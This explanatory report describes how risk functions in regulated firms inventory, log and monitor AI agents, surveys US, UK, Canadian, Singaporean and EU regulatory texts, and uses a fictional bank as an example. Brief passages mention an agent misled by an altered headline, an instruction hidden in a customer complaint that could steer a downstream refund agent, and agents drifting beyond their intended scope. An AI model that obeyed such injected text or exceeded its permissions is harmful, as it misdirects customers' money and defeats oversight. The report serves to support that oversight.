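# Central oversight of AI agents in regulated firms: inventories, usage data, error reports and observability

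## What a central risk function has to see

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for instance by querying a database or sending a payment. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms now run agents in many business lines, for work such as customer service, fraud checks, credit and software development. The central risk function, a firm-wide group that independently monitors the risks business lines take, has to oversee all of these agents. It seldom builds or operates them itself, so it relies on the lists, records, figures and complaints that reach it. It can't fully supervise the agents when this information is incomplete.

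Definitions of an agent vary. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, describes autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Most agents in finance probably have less autonomy than that. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term: supervised assistants, monitoring systems and execution modules with tight limits. The definition used here covers both kinds. Because the term is used so loosely, Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption sceptically. A bank's headline count of its agents means little until the bank has defined what counts as one.

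### How an agent differs from a model or a chatbot

Suppose a customer disputes a $180 card charge. A statistical model, of the kind banks have supervised for decades, uses the transaction details to estimate the probability of fraud, say 0.83, and an employee or a fixed rule decides what to do. A chatbot produces text, perhaps a summary of the refund policy, and the reader decides what to do next. An agent with the goal of resolving the dispute reads the complaint, looks up the transaction, compares it with the customer's history, refunds the $180, closes the case and saves a note for next time. An error by the agent may therefore lead to a payment before anyone reviews it.

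The harm an agent can do depends much more on its permissions than on how advanced its model is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, builds on this idea in a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). (Super Intelligence, or SI, has been the US administration's official name for all AI since autumn 2026, and implies no particular level of ability.) The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This report's definition of an agent excludes purely rules-based programs, but the same point applies to the agents it covers.

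An agent that takes several steps also has several chances to go wrong. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right in about 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰). Real errors are often not independent. The consultancy Deloitte warns that a defect in an agent's memory can distort how it interprets a task, and that small errors then compound as the agent works at speed. An agent can also cause problems without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, describes an agent that takes an unexpected action while pursuing its intended goal. A supervisor who relies on error alerts may miss such an action, because the agent may complete its task without raising one.

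Agents also keep state, which is information that carries over from one step or session to the next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. On day 1, a trading agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia shares and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. On day 3 the agent buys 2,000 shares, and on day 5 it adds another 1,000. A loss on day 9 prompts a review. A reviewer who pulls only the day 5 order will find a plausible rationale attached to it, but the error comes from the belief the agent stored on day 1.

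An agent can also change without any action by the firm, because vendors update the models they host. The configuration a bank validated may therefore not be the one it is running. Deloitte adds that banks often have little visibility into model updates in third-party agents, or into how those agents use memory and tools. Even without an update, an agent may make different decisions from the same inputs.

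Ren and colleagues argue that older rules for algorithms and models relied on assumptions that agents break. The rules assumed that someone had written down the decision logic, that the system's state was the firm's own book, which staff reconciled every day, and that a validated version would behave the same way until someone made a controlled change. Without those assumptions, a validation report from months ago is weak evidence of how an agent behaves today.

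A bank can't rely on its existing model inventory to show which AI agents it uses, because the inventory could comply fully with the April 2026 US guidance on model risk and list none of them. The OCC states that the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the guidance also narrows the word "model" to complex quantitative methods and excludes deterministic, rule-based processes.

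A central risk function has to watch more than the model. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that replied to the FSB's consultation, includes the whole system of delegated decisions, meaning the model and its prompts, memory, tools, permissions, data, points of human decision and downstream connections. That seems right, whatever the vendor's interest, because editing a prompt or adding a tool can alter an agent's behaviour as much as replacing the model can.

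### Four ways in

Many firms have some form of central approval desk for new technology. Lewis (2026), in *Your Next AI Risk Is Inside the Systems You Trust the Most*, describes the traditional sequence, in which a business team makes a request, the IT department assesses it, security reviews it, lawyers check the contract and leadership decides. This process depends on the request, but agents come into a firm by four routes, and on each the request can be missing or cover less than what ends up running.

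Technology teams build some agents themselves. Wells Fargo, for example, is developing custom agents with Google's Agentspace product, according to Deloitte. These agents are the most likely to go through the desk, since they need a budget and access to core systems. Problems tend to arise after approval. A team might get approval for an agent that reads loan files, then two months later give it a tool that edits them. Or the desk might approve a platform, and the team then builds thirty agents on it. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* similarly argues that reviews before launch miss delegation, tool use and actions that compound. IBM sells products in this area, though the argument does not depend on buying one.

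Other employees assemble agents with low-code tools, which replace most programming with menus and plain-language instructions. A claims handler can connect a mailbox, a spreadsheet and a page of instructions in an afternoon. The firm has already paid for the licence, so there is no purchase or software release to alert the desk. Lewis notes that Google's products also let staff share agents across an organisation unless an administrator changes the default. Lewis reports that Microsoft has said it can see more than 500,000 agents inside its own company. That figure does not separate staff-built agents from the rest, but a desk that reads proposals one at a time could not keep up with that many.

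Vendors add agents to software that the firm bought long ago. Lewis's examples are Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Salesforce. Suppose the desk reviewed a customer database in 2022 and approved it as a place to store records. A routine update in 2026 adds an agent that can read those records and trigger workflows, and staff may be able to use it before any compliance review. The supplier and product name stay the same, and perhaps the invoice does too. This is the hardest of the four routes to police through approvals, because the vendor adds the agent to a product the firm has already approved.

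Developers use coding agents, which read and edit code and run commands and tests. The FSB lists coding assistance among the established uses of AI in finance. Deloitte reports that PNC, a US bank, is using a group of coordinated agents to speed up work on its new mobile app. An approval desk will tend to treat a coding agent as a developer's tool and approve it once for everybody, but each developer can connect it to different systems. The agent also often works under the developer's own credentials, so the logs attribute its actions to the developer.

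### An invented bank

Aldermere Bank and all the figures about it are fictional. The bank has five business lines and 400 registered agents, which came in by the four routes as follows.

| Business line | Built by technology teams | Low-code | Inside bought software | Coding agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 40 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Payments | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 60 |
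| Commercial lending | 24 | 36 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Wealth management | 12 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| Markets | 34 | 30 | 8 | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 140 | 150 | 60 | 50 | 400 |

Six people in Aldermere's central risk function work on agents. Suppose that each of the firm's 400 agents completes 50 runs on an average working day, where a run is one pursuit of a goal from start to finish. The total is then 20,000 runs a day. A reviewer who needs five minutes to read the record of one run can read 96 in eight hours, so six reviewers can read 576, or 2.9% of the total, if they do nothing else. The team therefore can't rely on reading alone and needs data that somebody has already counted, sorted and flagged.

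The 400 is also only the number of agents in the inventory, and Aldermere does not know how many are running. If 500 were running, including all 400 in the inventory, the inventory's coverage (the share of running agents it lists) would be 80%.

### Why the centre depends on the people it oversees

Aldermere divides responsibility for risk into three lines of defence, as most large financial firms do. The first line consists of the business lines and technology teams that run the agents and own the risks. The second line, which includes the central risk function, oversees the first by setting standards, challenging decisions and monitoring results. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. For agents, Ren and colleagues assign development to the first line, independent validation to the second, and audit and incident review to the third. Ongoing monitoring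 is shared.

The sharing is uneven, though. Aldermere's payments team runs its agents, decides what they log, administers the accounts they use and hears the first complaints, while the central team receives a data feed. The central team is valuable to the bank because it is independent, yet it relies on evidence collected by the people it supervises.

Error reports can mislead a central risk function without anyone intending it. If a platform upgrade switches off error logging for a dozen agents, the central dashboard shows zero errors for them, just as it would if they had made none. The head of a business line also has little reason to volunteer that a popular agent is often wrong.

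Ren and colleagues offer a partial remedy by ranking evidence about agents the way an auditor would. The agent's own explanation ranks lowest, followed by internal logs, then repeat runs and stress tests, then inspection of the model, and finally outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement, which ranks highest. In their hypothetical trade, the agent's records show 3,000 Nvidia shares and the broker's show 2,800. They argue that nobody should sign off a stage of work on the agent's account alone. A similar rule would suit the central risk function when it deals with the first line. For each important fact, it should have at least one source that the agent's owner does not control. The bank's access-management system and its vendors' bills are obvious candidates.

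### Six questions and the instruments that answer them

Lewis lists questions leaders should ask about agents, including where they are, what they can do, who controls them and who reviews the logs. A central risk function should ask these four questions and two more, about errors and reporting.

| Question | Instrument | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist? | Agent inventory | Registrations by business lines, plus the centre's own searches |
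| Who owns them? | Agent inventory | Registrations, checked against staff records |
| What may they do? | Agent inventory | Registered permissions, checked against the access-management system |
| What did they do? | Telemetry | The platforms on which the agents run |
| How often are they wrong? | Feedback channels and usage analytics | Users, customers and reviewers for the errors; platforms for the number of runs |
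| Who was told? | Risk report | The centre's own record of what it sent, to whom and when |

An agent inventory lists each of the firm's agents with its owner, purpose, permissions, risk tier and status. The risk tier classifies an agent by the harm its failure or misuse could do. Half of the questions depend on this list, and an agent missing from it will usually be missing from the other instruments too, because nobody will have connected its records to them.

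Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. It comes as logs (time-stamped entries for single events), metrics (numbers over time, such as failed payments per hour) and traces. A trace is the linked record of everything an agent did in one run, and each step in it is called a span. The disputed card charge would produce one trace with six spans, from reading the complaint to saving the note.

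Observability is the ability to tell from such records what an agent did and on what basis. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. A firm can store a lot of telemetry and still fail this test. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method that Ren and colleagues cite identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

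A central risk function needs both error reports and usage data to estimate how often an agent makes errors. The errors of most concern with language models are hallucinations, which are outputs presented as fact that are false or not supported by their sources. Software catches some of them, but for many others the firm relies on a feedback channel, through which users, customers or reviewers report an agent's errors to people who can act on them. Usage analytics show who uses which agents, for what, how often and with what result, so the firm can compare the number of reports with the number of runs. Suppose Aldermere receives 12 reports in a month about a retail agent that ran 6,000 times and 12 about a lending agent that ran 300 times. The reported error rates are then 0.2% and 4%. The true rates may well be higher, because people report only the errors they notice and take the trouble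 to report.

The last question is the easiest to neglect. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework as suggesting that internal reporting may cover incidents, control exceptions and accountable owners, among other things. Whatever it covers, the report has to reach someone with the authority to restrict or stop an agent, and the central risk function needs a record that this person received it. Suppose Aldermere's retail agent had quoted a wrong overdraft fee to all 12 customers who complained about it. The contact centre corrects each fee, apologises and closes the case. The bank now has 12 accurate records of the same fault, but the agent keeps quoting the wrong fee and nobody on the risk committee has heard about it.

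## What regulators expect firms to record and report

A UK bank that handled the overdraft complaints as Aldermere did would probably have broken a general rule on complaint handling. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat their customers, requires firms to look for causes that individual complaints share and to fix recurring problems, whether a clerk, a letter template or an agent quoted the wrong fee. Many of the binding duties that matter for agents similarly apply to complaints, loans, payments or trades, and a firm keeps those duties when it hands the work to software. The texts that discuss agents by name tend to have less legal force.

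A firm that breaks a law or a binding rule can face a fine or a court case. A supervisory expectation describes what a supervisor regards as good practice, and a firm that does something else should be ready to explain why. An aid for examiners only lists things the supervisor's own staff might look at. The central risk function needs to distinguish between these when it briefs the board. Treating a statute as optional is a much worse mistake than presenting an examiner's prompt as a legal requirement, but the second mistake may still lead the bank to pay for logs that nobody demanded.

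### US model risk guidance leaves agents out

The main US text used to be SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It called for information on models in use, in development or recently retired, and banks built their model inventories around it. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

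The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't specify what banks should record about an agent. Even for the statistical models it does cover, the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Model inventories remain after the change, and the consultancy Patomak still counts them among the core pillars of model risk management in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. But they may get shorter. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the narrower definition of a model as an attempt to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers, and the consultancy KPMG thinks it allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping". Removing a spreadsheet from the inventory is reasonable, but removing agents is riskier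 because a bank that has tracked some of them only there will lose sight of them. It should move those agents to an agent inventory first.

Commentators say the exclusion does not excuse firms from acting. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the agencies left agents out because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing risk management expectations still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, agrees with removing a framework that did not fit but objects to the lack of a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor their agents.

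The second piece also points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label. This is weaker support than it looks, because the Act governs which agency documents must go to Congress for review, and a document can be a rule in that sense without giving an examiner grounds to penalise a bank that departs from it.

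The prediction about examiners has held up better. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in every routine examination. Banking law also lets both agencies act against unsafe or unsound practices, even without guidance on the technology involved. US banks therefore have to answer questions about their agents without an official list of acceptable answers. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, by the consultancy CRA (2026), still described that request as planned.

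### What OCC examiners may look for

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, the examiners' framework introduced earlier in this report. It has sixteen components, including governance, performance monitoring, documentation and reporting. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and says it creates no enforceable standards.

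Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component uses "may" throughout, so restating its items as requirements would change their meaning. A "complete inventory" may support the board and senior management. It may link each agent's permitted uses to its owner, its origin, its degree of autonomy, and the arrangements for monitoring it and for carrying on without it. Before launch, and again after a material change, the bank may write down what the agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it.

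In one firmer sentence of its own summary, the OCC says banks "should" use their ordinary risk management framework to identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that AI adds to existing categories such as credit, compliance and operational risk. If Aldermere's lending agents misread income documents, the OCC would be concerned with the bank's credit risk and its compliance with lending law, and would not look for a separate AI risk score.

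The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says it does not require banks to add up their AI risk across the whole bank. Aldermere's firm-wide view of its 400 agents is therefore voluntary. Aldermere has good reason to maintain it, since a fault in one vendor's model could affect lending, payments and customer service at the same time. But the central team would be wrong to tell the business lines that the OCC requires it.

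Morrison Foerster report that the framework's monitoring and "in-line real time observability", which applies while an agent is still running, may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A monthly average can hide such events. If one run in 100,000 sends a payment to the wrong account, Aldermere's 20,000 runs a day will misdirect a payment about once every five working days. The success rate is still 99.999%, which a dashboard with one decimal place rounds to 100.0%. To catch these errors, the bank has to check payments individually or set an alert for misdirected payments.

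Besides the incidents, owners and control exceptions mentioned earlier, Morrison Foerster's list for the reporting component includes material uses, significant changes, compensation or other remedies for customers, concentrations and the results of assurance work. Concentrations are perhaps the most useful item for a central team, because no single business line can see them. The head of payments knows which model the payments agents use, but has no reason to know that commercial lending uses it too.

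Logs can give a bank another sensitive dataset to protect. A complete trace of a customer dispute contains the customer's transactions and perhaps the reasons they gave for being short of money. The framework's data governance component may extend to data that the system creates, including prompts, outputs, logs and user feedback, and its privacy component covers minimisation and deletion. The central risk function should agree a retention period with the privacy team before it asks for complete logs.

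A bank can reasonably use the framework to anticipate what examiners may ask. For an agent that moves money, preparing the listed information in advance takes much less effort than assembling it during questioning. Most of that work would be wasted on an agent that formats meeting notes, and the OCC's emphasis on consequences supports skipping it.

### Brokers and their agents' activity logs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises US brokerage firms and can discipline those that break its rules. Its annual oversight report instead summarizes what FINRA has learned from its oversight, which firms can use to strengthen compliance, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). The 2026 edition, published on 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory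 Oversight Report* (2025).

In that edition FINRA suggested that firms track agents' actions and decisions, monitor which systems they access, and decide where a person must stay involved. For generative AI in general, its examples of monitoring included storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when. Recording the version takes little effort, and without that record a firm can't tell whether a bad answer in March came from the model it tested in January or from one the vendor substituted in February.

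The successor appeared on 7 December 2026. As Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors, and that limited auditability may worsen these risks. Its suggested practices include detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI tools, double the share a year earlier. That figure counts firms that reported any use, so it doesn't measure how many agents they run.

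FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. This is far more restrictive than the OCC's "may" sentences. If Aldermere's wealth management business includes a brokerage firm, Aldermere's central team could check in an afternoon whether any of that business's 50 agents have permission to access those systems. Somebody should be able to explain any such permission, though it would not be a breach.

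FINRA states that its *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which collects observations on members' use of agents, creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones. Those include the recordkeeping rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. The rules cover a message that an agent sends to a client about an order, just as if a broker had written it. They may well not cover the agent's internal steps, such as the documents it retrieved before writing. If an agent sent a client a false statement, the broker could therefore have a copy of the message but no record of where the error came from.

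### Expectations in the UK, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, set out its expectations for model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. These took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to keep a comprehensive inventory that shows where model risk arises, provides information for management and shows which models depend on each other. Entries should cover each model's purpose and use, assumptions and limitations, validation findings and governance details.

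The PRA's definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it plausibly covers the language model inside an agent. It fits the agent as a whole less well. Suppose Aldermere's 400 agents run on six language models. On a narrow reading, a model inventory with six rows would be complete, but it wouldn't show which agents can issue refunds. On a broader reading, each agent is a separate use and should have its own row. A bank that wants to supervise its agents needs to list each one, even if it concludes that the narrow reading meets its minimum duty.

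Canada's guideline E-23 partly settles this question by including AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks and insurers at federal level, published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects firms to keep an enterprise-wide inventory and lists the information to hold on each model, such as its owner, risk rating and approved uses. A bank operating in both Canada and the US may therefore have an agent that falls outside the US guidance but uses a model that belongs in the Canadian inventory. CRA describes the wider pattern as "increasingly divergent international approaches".

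Singapore has come closest to a supervisory text specifically about AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on draft guidelines for AI, including AI agents. The draft expected financial institutions to identify where they use AI and to keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory. The entries could be use cases, systems or models, so a firm that chooses well can avoid the six-row problem. Firms would then rate each entry by its potential impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

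MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. A firm that designed its inventory around the draft has until then to bring it into line with the final text. MAS plans a further consultation on agents in 2027, so the firm would be wise to leave room for extra fields on them. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

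### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not list credit assessments of companies as high-risk. If 14 of the 400 agents at a European Aldermere assessed individual borrowers, the logging requirement would cover 3.5% of the agents. The others could send payments and quote fees without triggering it.

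Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. A bank that builds a credit agent for itself would usually be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

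A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A customer refused a loan in January might not complain until September, by which time a bank that kept the logs for only six months would have deleted them.

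Banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them for longer than six months. They meet the general monitoring duty by complying with their own sector's internal governance rules. The Act does not require a bank to build a second monitoring system if its existing one covers its credit agents.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

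The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services and to give it to their supervisor on request. It also requires inventories of technology assets. Neither duty is specific to AI agents, but both help a central team find them.

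The register lists contracts, so the central risk function could use it to find suppliers to question, but not to count agents. Suppose the 60 agents inside Aldermere's bought software come from 20 suppliers. The register would already have contained those 20 contracts before any of the agents existed, because suppliers can add agents in a routine update, which needs no new contract.

DORA also obliges firms to record ICT-related incidents and report major ones. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A hallucination may not qualify as an ICT-related incident, because such an incident has to compromise the security of the firm's systems, and an agent can invent an overdraft fee on a secure system. If a firm's DORA process is its only formal route for reporting technology problems, staff may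 conclude that there is nowhere to report a wrong answer.

### International practices, insurance and health care

The FSB's 2026 sound practices have the least authority over individual firms. The FSB has no legal power over national authorities or banks, and its text is still a consultation report. It matters because national supervisors may later draw on it. The FSB also has a practical interest in what firms record. In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption, it found that authorities struggled with data gaps and a lack of common definitions. If one bank counts models, a second counts use cases and a third counts agents, their supervisor can't add the three figures.

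E-23, the MAS guidelines and DORA also cover insurers. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that many states have since issued. Regulators in those states expect insurers to have a written programme for AI, including inventories and descriptions of predictive models, and may ask for the documents. In health care, the security rule under HIPAA, the US law on health data, requires hospitals and health insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. That activity includes an agent reading a patient's file, although the rule predates such agents by two decades. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent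 organisation. This reporting is voluntary, and the texts described here contain no close equivalent for finance.

### Whether any text prescribes a record format

No regulator seems to have designed a form for recording an agent's complete run, but several have prescribed related records in detail.

Article 12 of the AI Act mostly describes what logs must achieve and leaves their contents open. However, it lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The log must show when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. EU legislators were therefore able to specify fields when they wanted to, but they did not do so for credit agents.

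DORA's register also uses standard templates, which the European Commission laid down in 2024. Each entry describes a contract and its supplier. EU rules on securities trading cover an agent's actions more directly. Firms report their transactions in a fixed format, with a field that identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. An AI agent that chose a trade would presumably need an identifier there. In the Nvidia example from Ren and colleagues, such a report would have linked the agent to the purchase of 1,000 shares on day 5, but would not have mentioned the altered headline on day 1.

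In the US, the SEC allows brokers to keep required electronic records on systems that permit changes if a time-stamped audit trail shows every change and deletion and, where applicable, who made it. This rule covers how brokers preserve records but doesn't specify which of an agent's steps they have to record.

The OCC and FINRA texts that discuss agents by name disclaim any new requirements, so neither can prescribe a format for records. Neither US bank supervision nor the EU's two main laws prescribes a format that lists the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and approvals a firm must store for each run. This may not be true of every national rule, and it could change, because ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which a regulator could adopt by reference.

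Until a regulator sets a format, each firm chooses its own. If Aldermere leaves the choice to its business lines, it may end up with five formats, and the central team will spend its time converting records. The central risk function should therefore set one minimum format for the whole bank and check it against the trade reports, communications records and incident notices that the law already requires.

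Most of the texts scale the work to the harm an agent could do, and several expect an inventory with a named owner for each entry. They differ most in what firms should count.

| Text | Legal force | What the firm lists | What it logs, monitors or reports | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance | Models, narrowly defined | Ongoing monitoring of models | Excluded |
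| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | Aid for examiners | AI uses, in an inventory that "may" be complete | Real-time observability and internal reports, all as "may" | Covered by name |
| FINRA oversight reports (US) | Observations and suggested practices | No set list | Detailed logs of agents' activity | Covered by name |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Supervisory expectation from October 2027 | AI use cases, systems or models, in the 2025 draft | Monitoring of AI in use, in the 2025 draft | Covered in the draft; further consultation in 2027 |
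| SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectation | Models | Model performance and information for management | Not named; the language model plausibly counts |
| E-23 (Canada) | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | Models, including AI methods | Model performance | The AI model counts |
| AI Act (EU) | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 at the earliest | No general inventory for private deployers | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; serious incidents | Covered if the use is high-risk |
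| DORA (EU) | Law, in application since January 2025 | ICT contracts and technology assets | ICT-related incidents; rapid notice of major ones | Not named; covered as technology |
| FSB sound practices | Consultation report with no legal force | No binding list | No binding duty | Discussed by name |

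## Building the agent inventory

A central risk function needs an inventory first, because logs and complaints are of little use until someone can link them to a known agent and owner. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. They report a "near-universal consensus" that a firm needs a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One interviewee said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

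The consensus on inventories comes from ten interviews, a small sample, and not from the study's survey of 370 executives. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for informing the study. In the survey, 80.2% rated automated blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The better argument for starting with the inventory is that both controls need one. For example, software can't block an agent for breaking its policy unless someone has recorded which policy applies to it.

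### What counts as one entry

Suppose Aldermere uses agents to resolve card disputes. One agent takes in the complaint, another investigates and a third pays the refund, and the bank runs separate versions of all three for debit, credit, business and prepaid cards. It handles 1,000 disputes on an average day, and each of the three agents working on a dispute starts a new copy of itself for that case. The eight intake and investigation agents share two read-only accounts, while each of the four refund agents has its own.

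| Unit of count | Entries | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | 1 | What does the bank use agents for, and which executive is responsible? |
| Credential (an account or key that gives access to systems) | 6 | What could a thief do with this key, and what stops if the bank cancels it? |
| Agent definition (the model, instructions, tools and permissions that a team releases together) | 12 | Which agents exist, who owns them and what may they do? |
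| Running instance | 3,000 a day | What happened in this customer's case? |

A list with one line for card disputes would suit a board paper, but it would hide that only four of the twelve agents can pay anyone. Listing every instance would add about 750,000 rows in a year of 250 working days, so instances belong in the telemetry. Credentials matter in an emergency because cancelling one shared account would stop four agents at once.

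The agent definition is the best unit for the inventory, and each entry should also record the use case and the credential. Aldermere's 400 registered agents are definitions. The bank also needs a rule for copies. It could let two agents share an entry only if they have the same owner, purpose and permissions. If 300 developers use the same coding agent with three different sets of permissions, the bank should have three entries for it.

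The choice of unit also explains much of one industry complaint. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told MAS that its draft guidelines did not make clear whether several agents on one system needed separate entries, which could produce "an unmanageable inventory". Twelve entries are manageable, though 3,000 a day would not be. ASIFMA also fairly asked MAS not to use "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably, since counting each gives a different total. MAS could settle the point in the 2027 consultation on agents that Tan describes in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

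### What an entry contains

The example below describes Aldermere's credit card refund agent. The owner supplies most of the answers, and the last column gives the central risk function a way to check them.

| Field | Specimen entry | Where the centre can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RB-0147 | Label on the agent's credential and logs |
| Accountable owner | Head of card disputes, with a named deputy | Staff records |
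| Purpose | Refund disputed credit card charges of up to $200 after an investigation | Approval record |
| Forbidden uses | Refunds to any account except the card charged; fee waivers | Limits set in the payment system |
| Model and version | Supplier's language model, release of 3 August 2026; instructions, version 14 | Platform settings |
| Tools and permissions | Read the case file; refund up to $200; close the case | Access-management system |
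| Data reached | Customer's name, card transactions and past disputes | Access-management system |
| Autonomy | Acts alone up to $200; passes larger charges to an employee | Sample of traces |
| Customer impact | Direct: customer's money and the outcome of a complaint | Complaint records |
| Vendor | Outside supplier for the model; the bank built the rest | Contract register |
| Upstream agents | RB-0143, which investigates | Traces |
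| Downstream agents | RB-0162, which writes to the customer | Traces |
| Risk tier | High | The centre's own assessment |
| Status | Live | Platform settings |
| Last review | 14 September 2026 | Review file |
| Shutdown contact | Payments operations desk, staffed day and night | A test call |

The permissions field should list what the agent can do, which may be far more than its task requires. Elsayed and Jones report that agents in companies usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. A health care interviewee said that if a colleague who can see patient records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can see those records too. Elsayed and Jones therefore want each entry to include evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task needs.

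The upstream and downstream fields let the bank map what each agent can affect indirectly. Aldermere's intake agent can't pay anyone, but it reads customers' messages and passes a summary to the investigation agent, which passes a finding to the refund agent. A customer who hides an instruction in a complaint might therefore influence a payment two steps later. One interviewee in the same study wanted to see such second- and third-degree connections on a graph. If every entry names its immediate neighbours, software can draw that graph for the whole bank.

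Each inventory entry should name one owner, because a question addressed to five people may go unanswered. However, practitioners at a Risk.net roundtable in June 2026 warned that making one person accountable often puts the burden on someone with little control over the outcome, according to the sponsored article *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*. The head of card disputes, for instance, doesn't choose when the model supplier releases an update. The owner therefore needs the authority to have the agent stopped, and separate fields can name the people responsible for the model and the platform.

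When an agent is part of purchased software, the bank may not know its model, the model's version or the data it reaches. GFMA (2026), the global alliance to which ASIFMA belongs, points out that financial firms often lack both this information and the bargaining power to get it. The inventory entry should in that case read "vendor has not disclosed" and give the date on which the bank asked, because an empty field could also mean that nobody asked.

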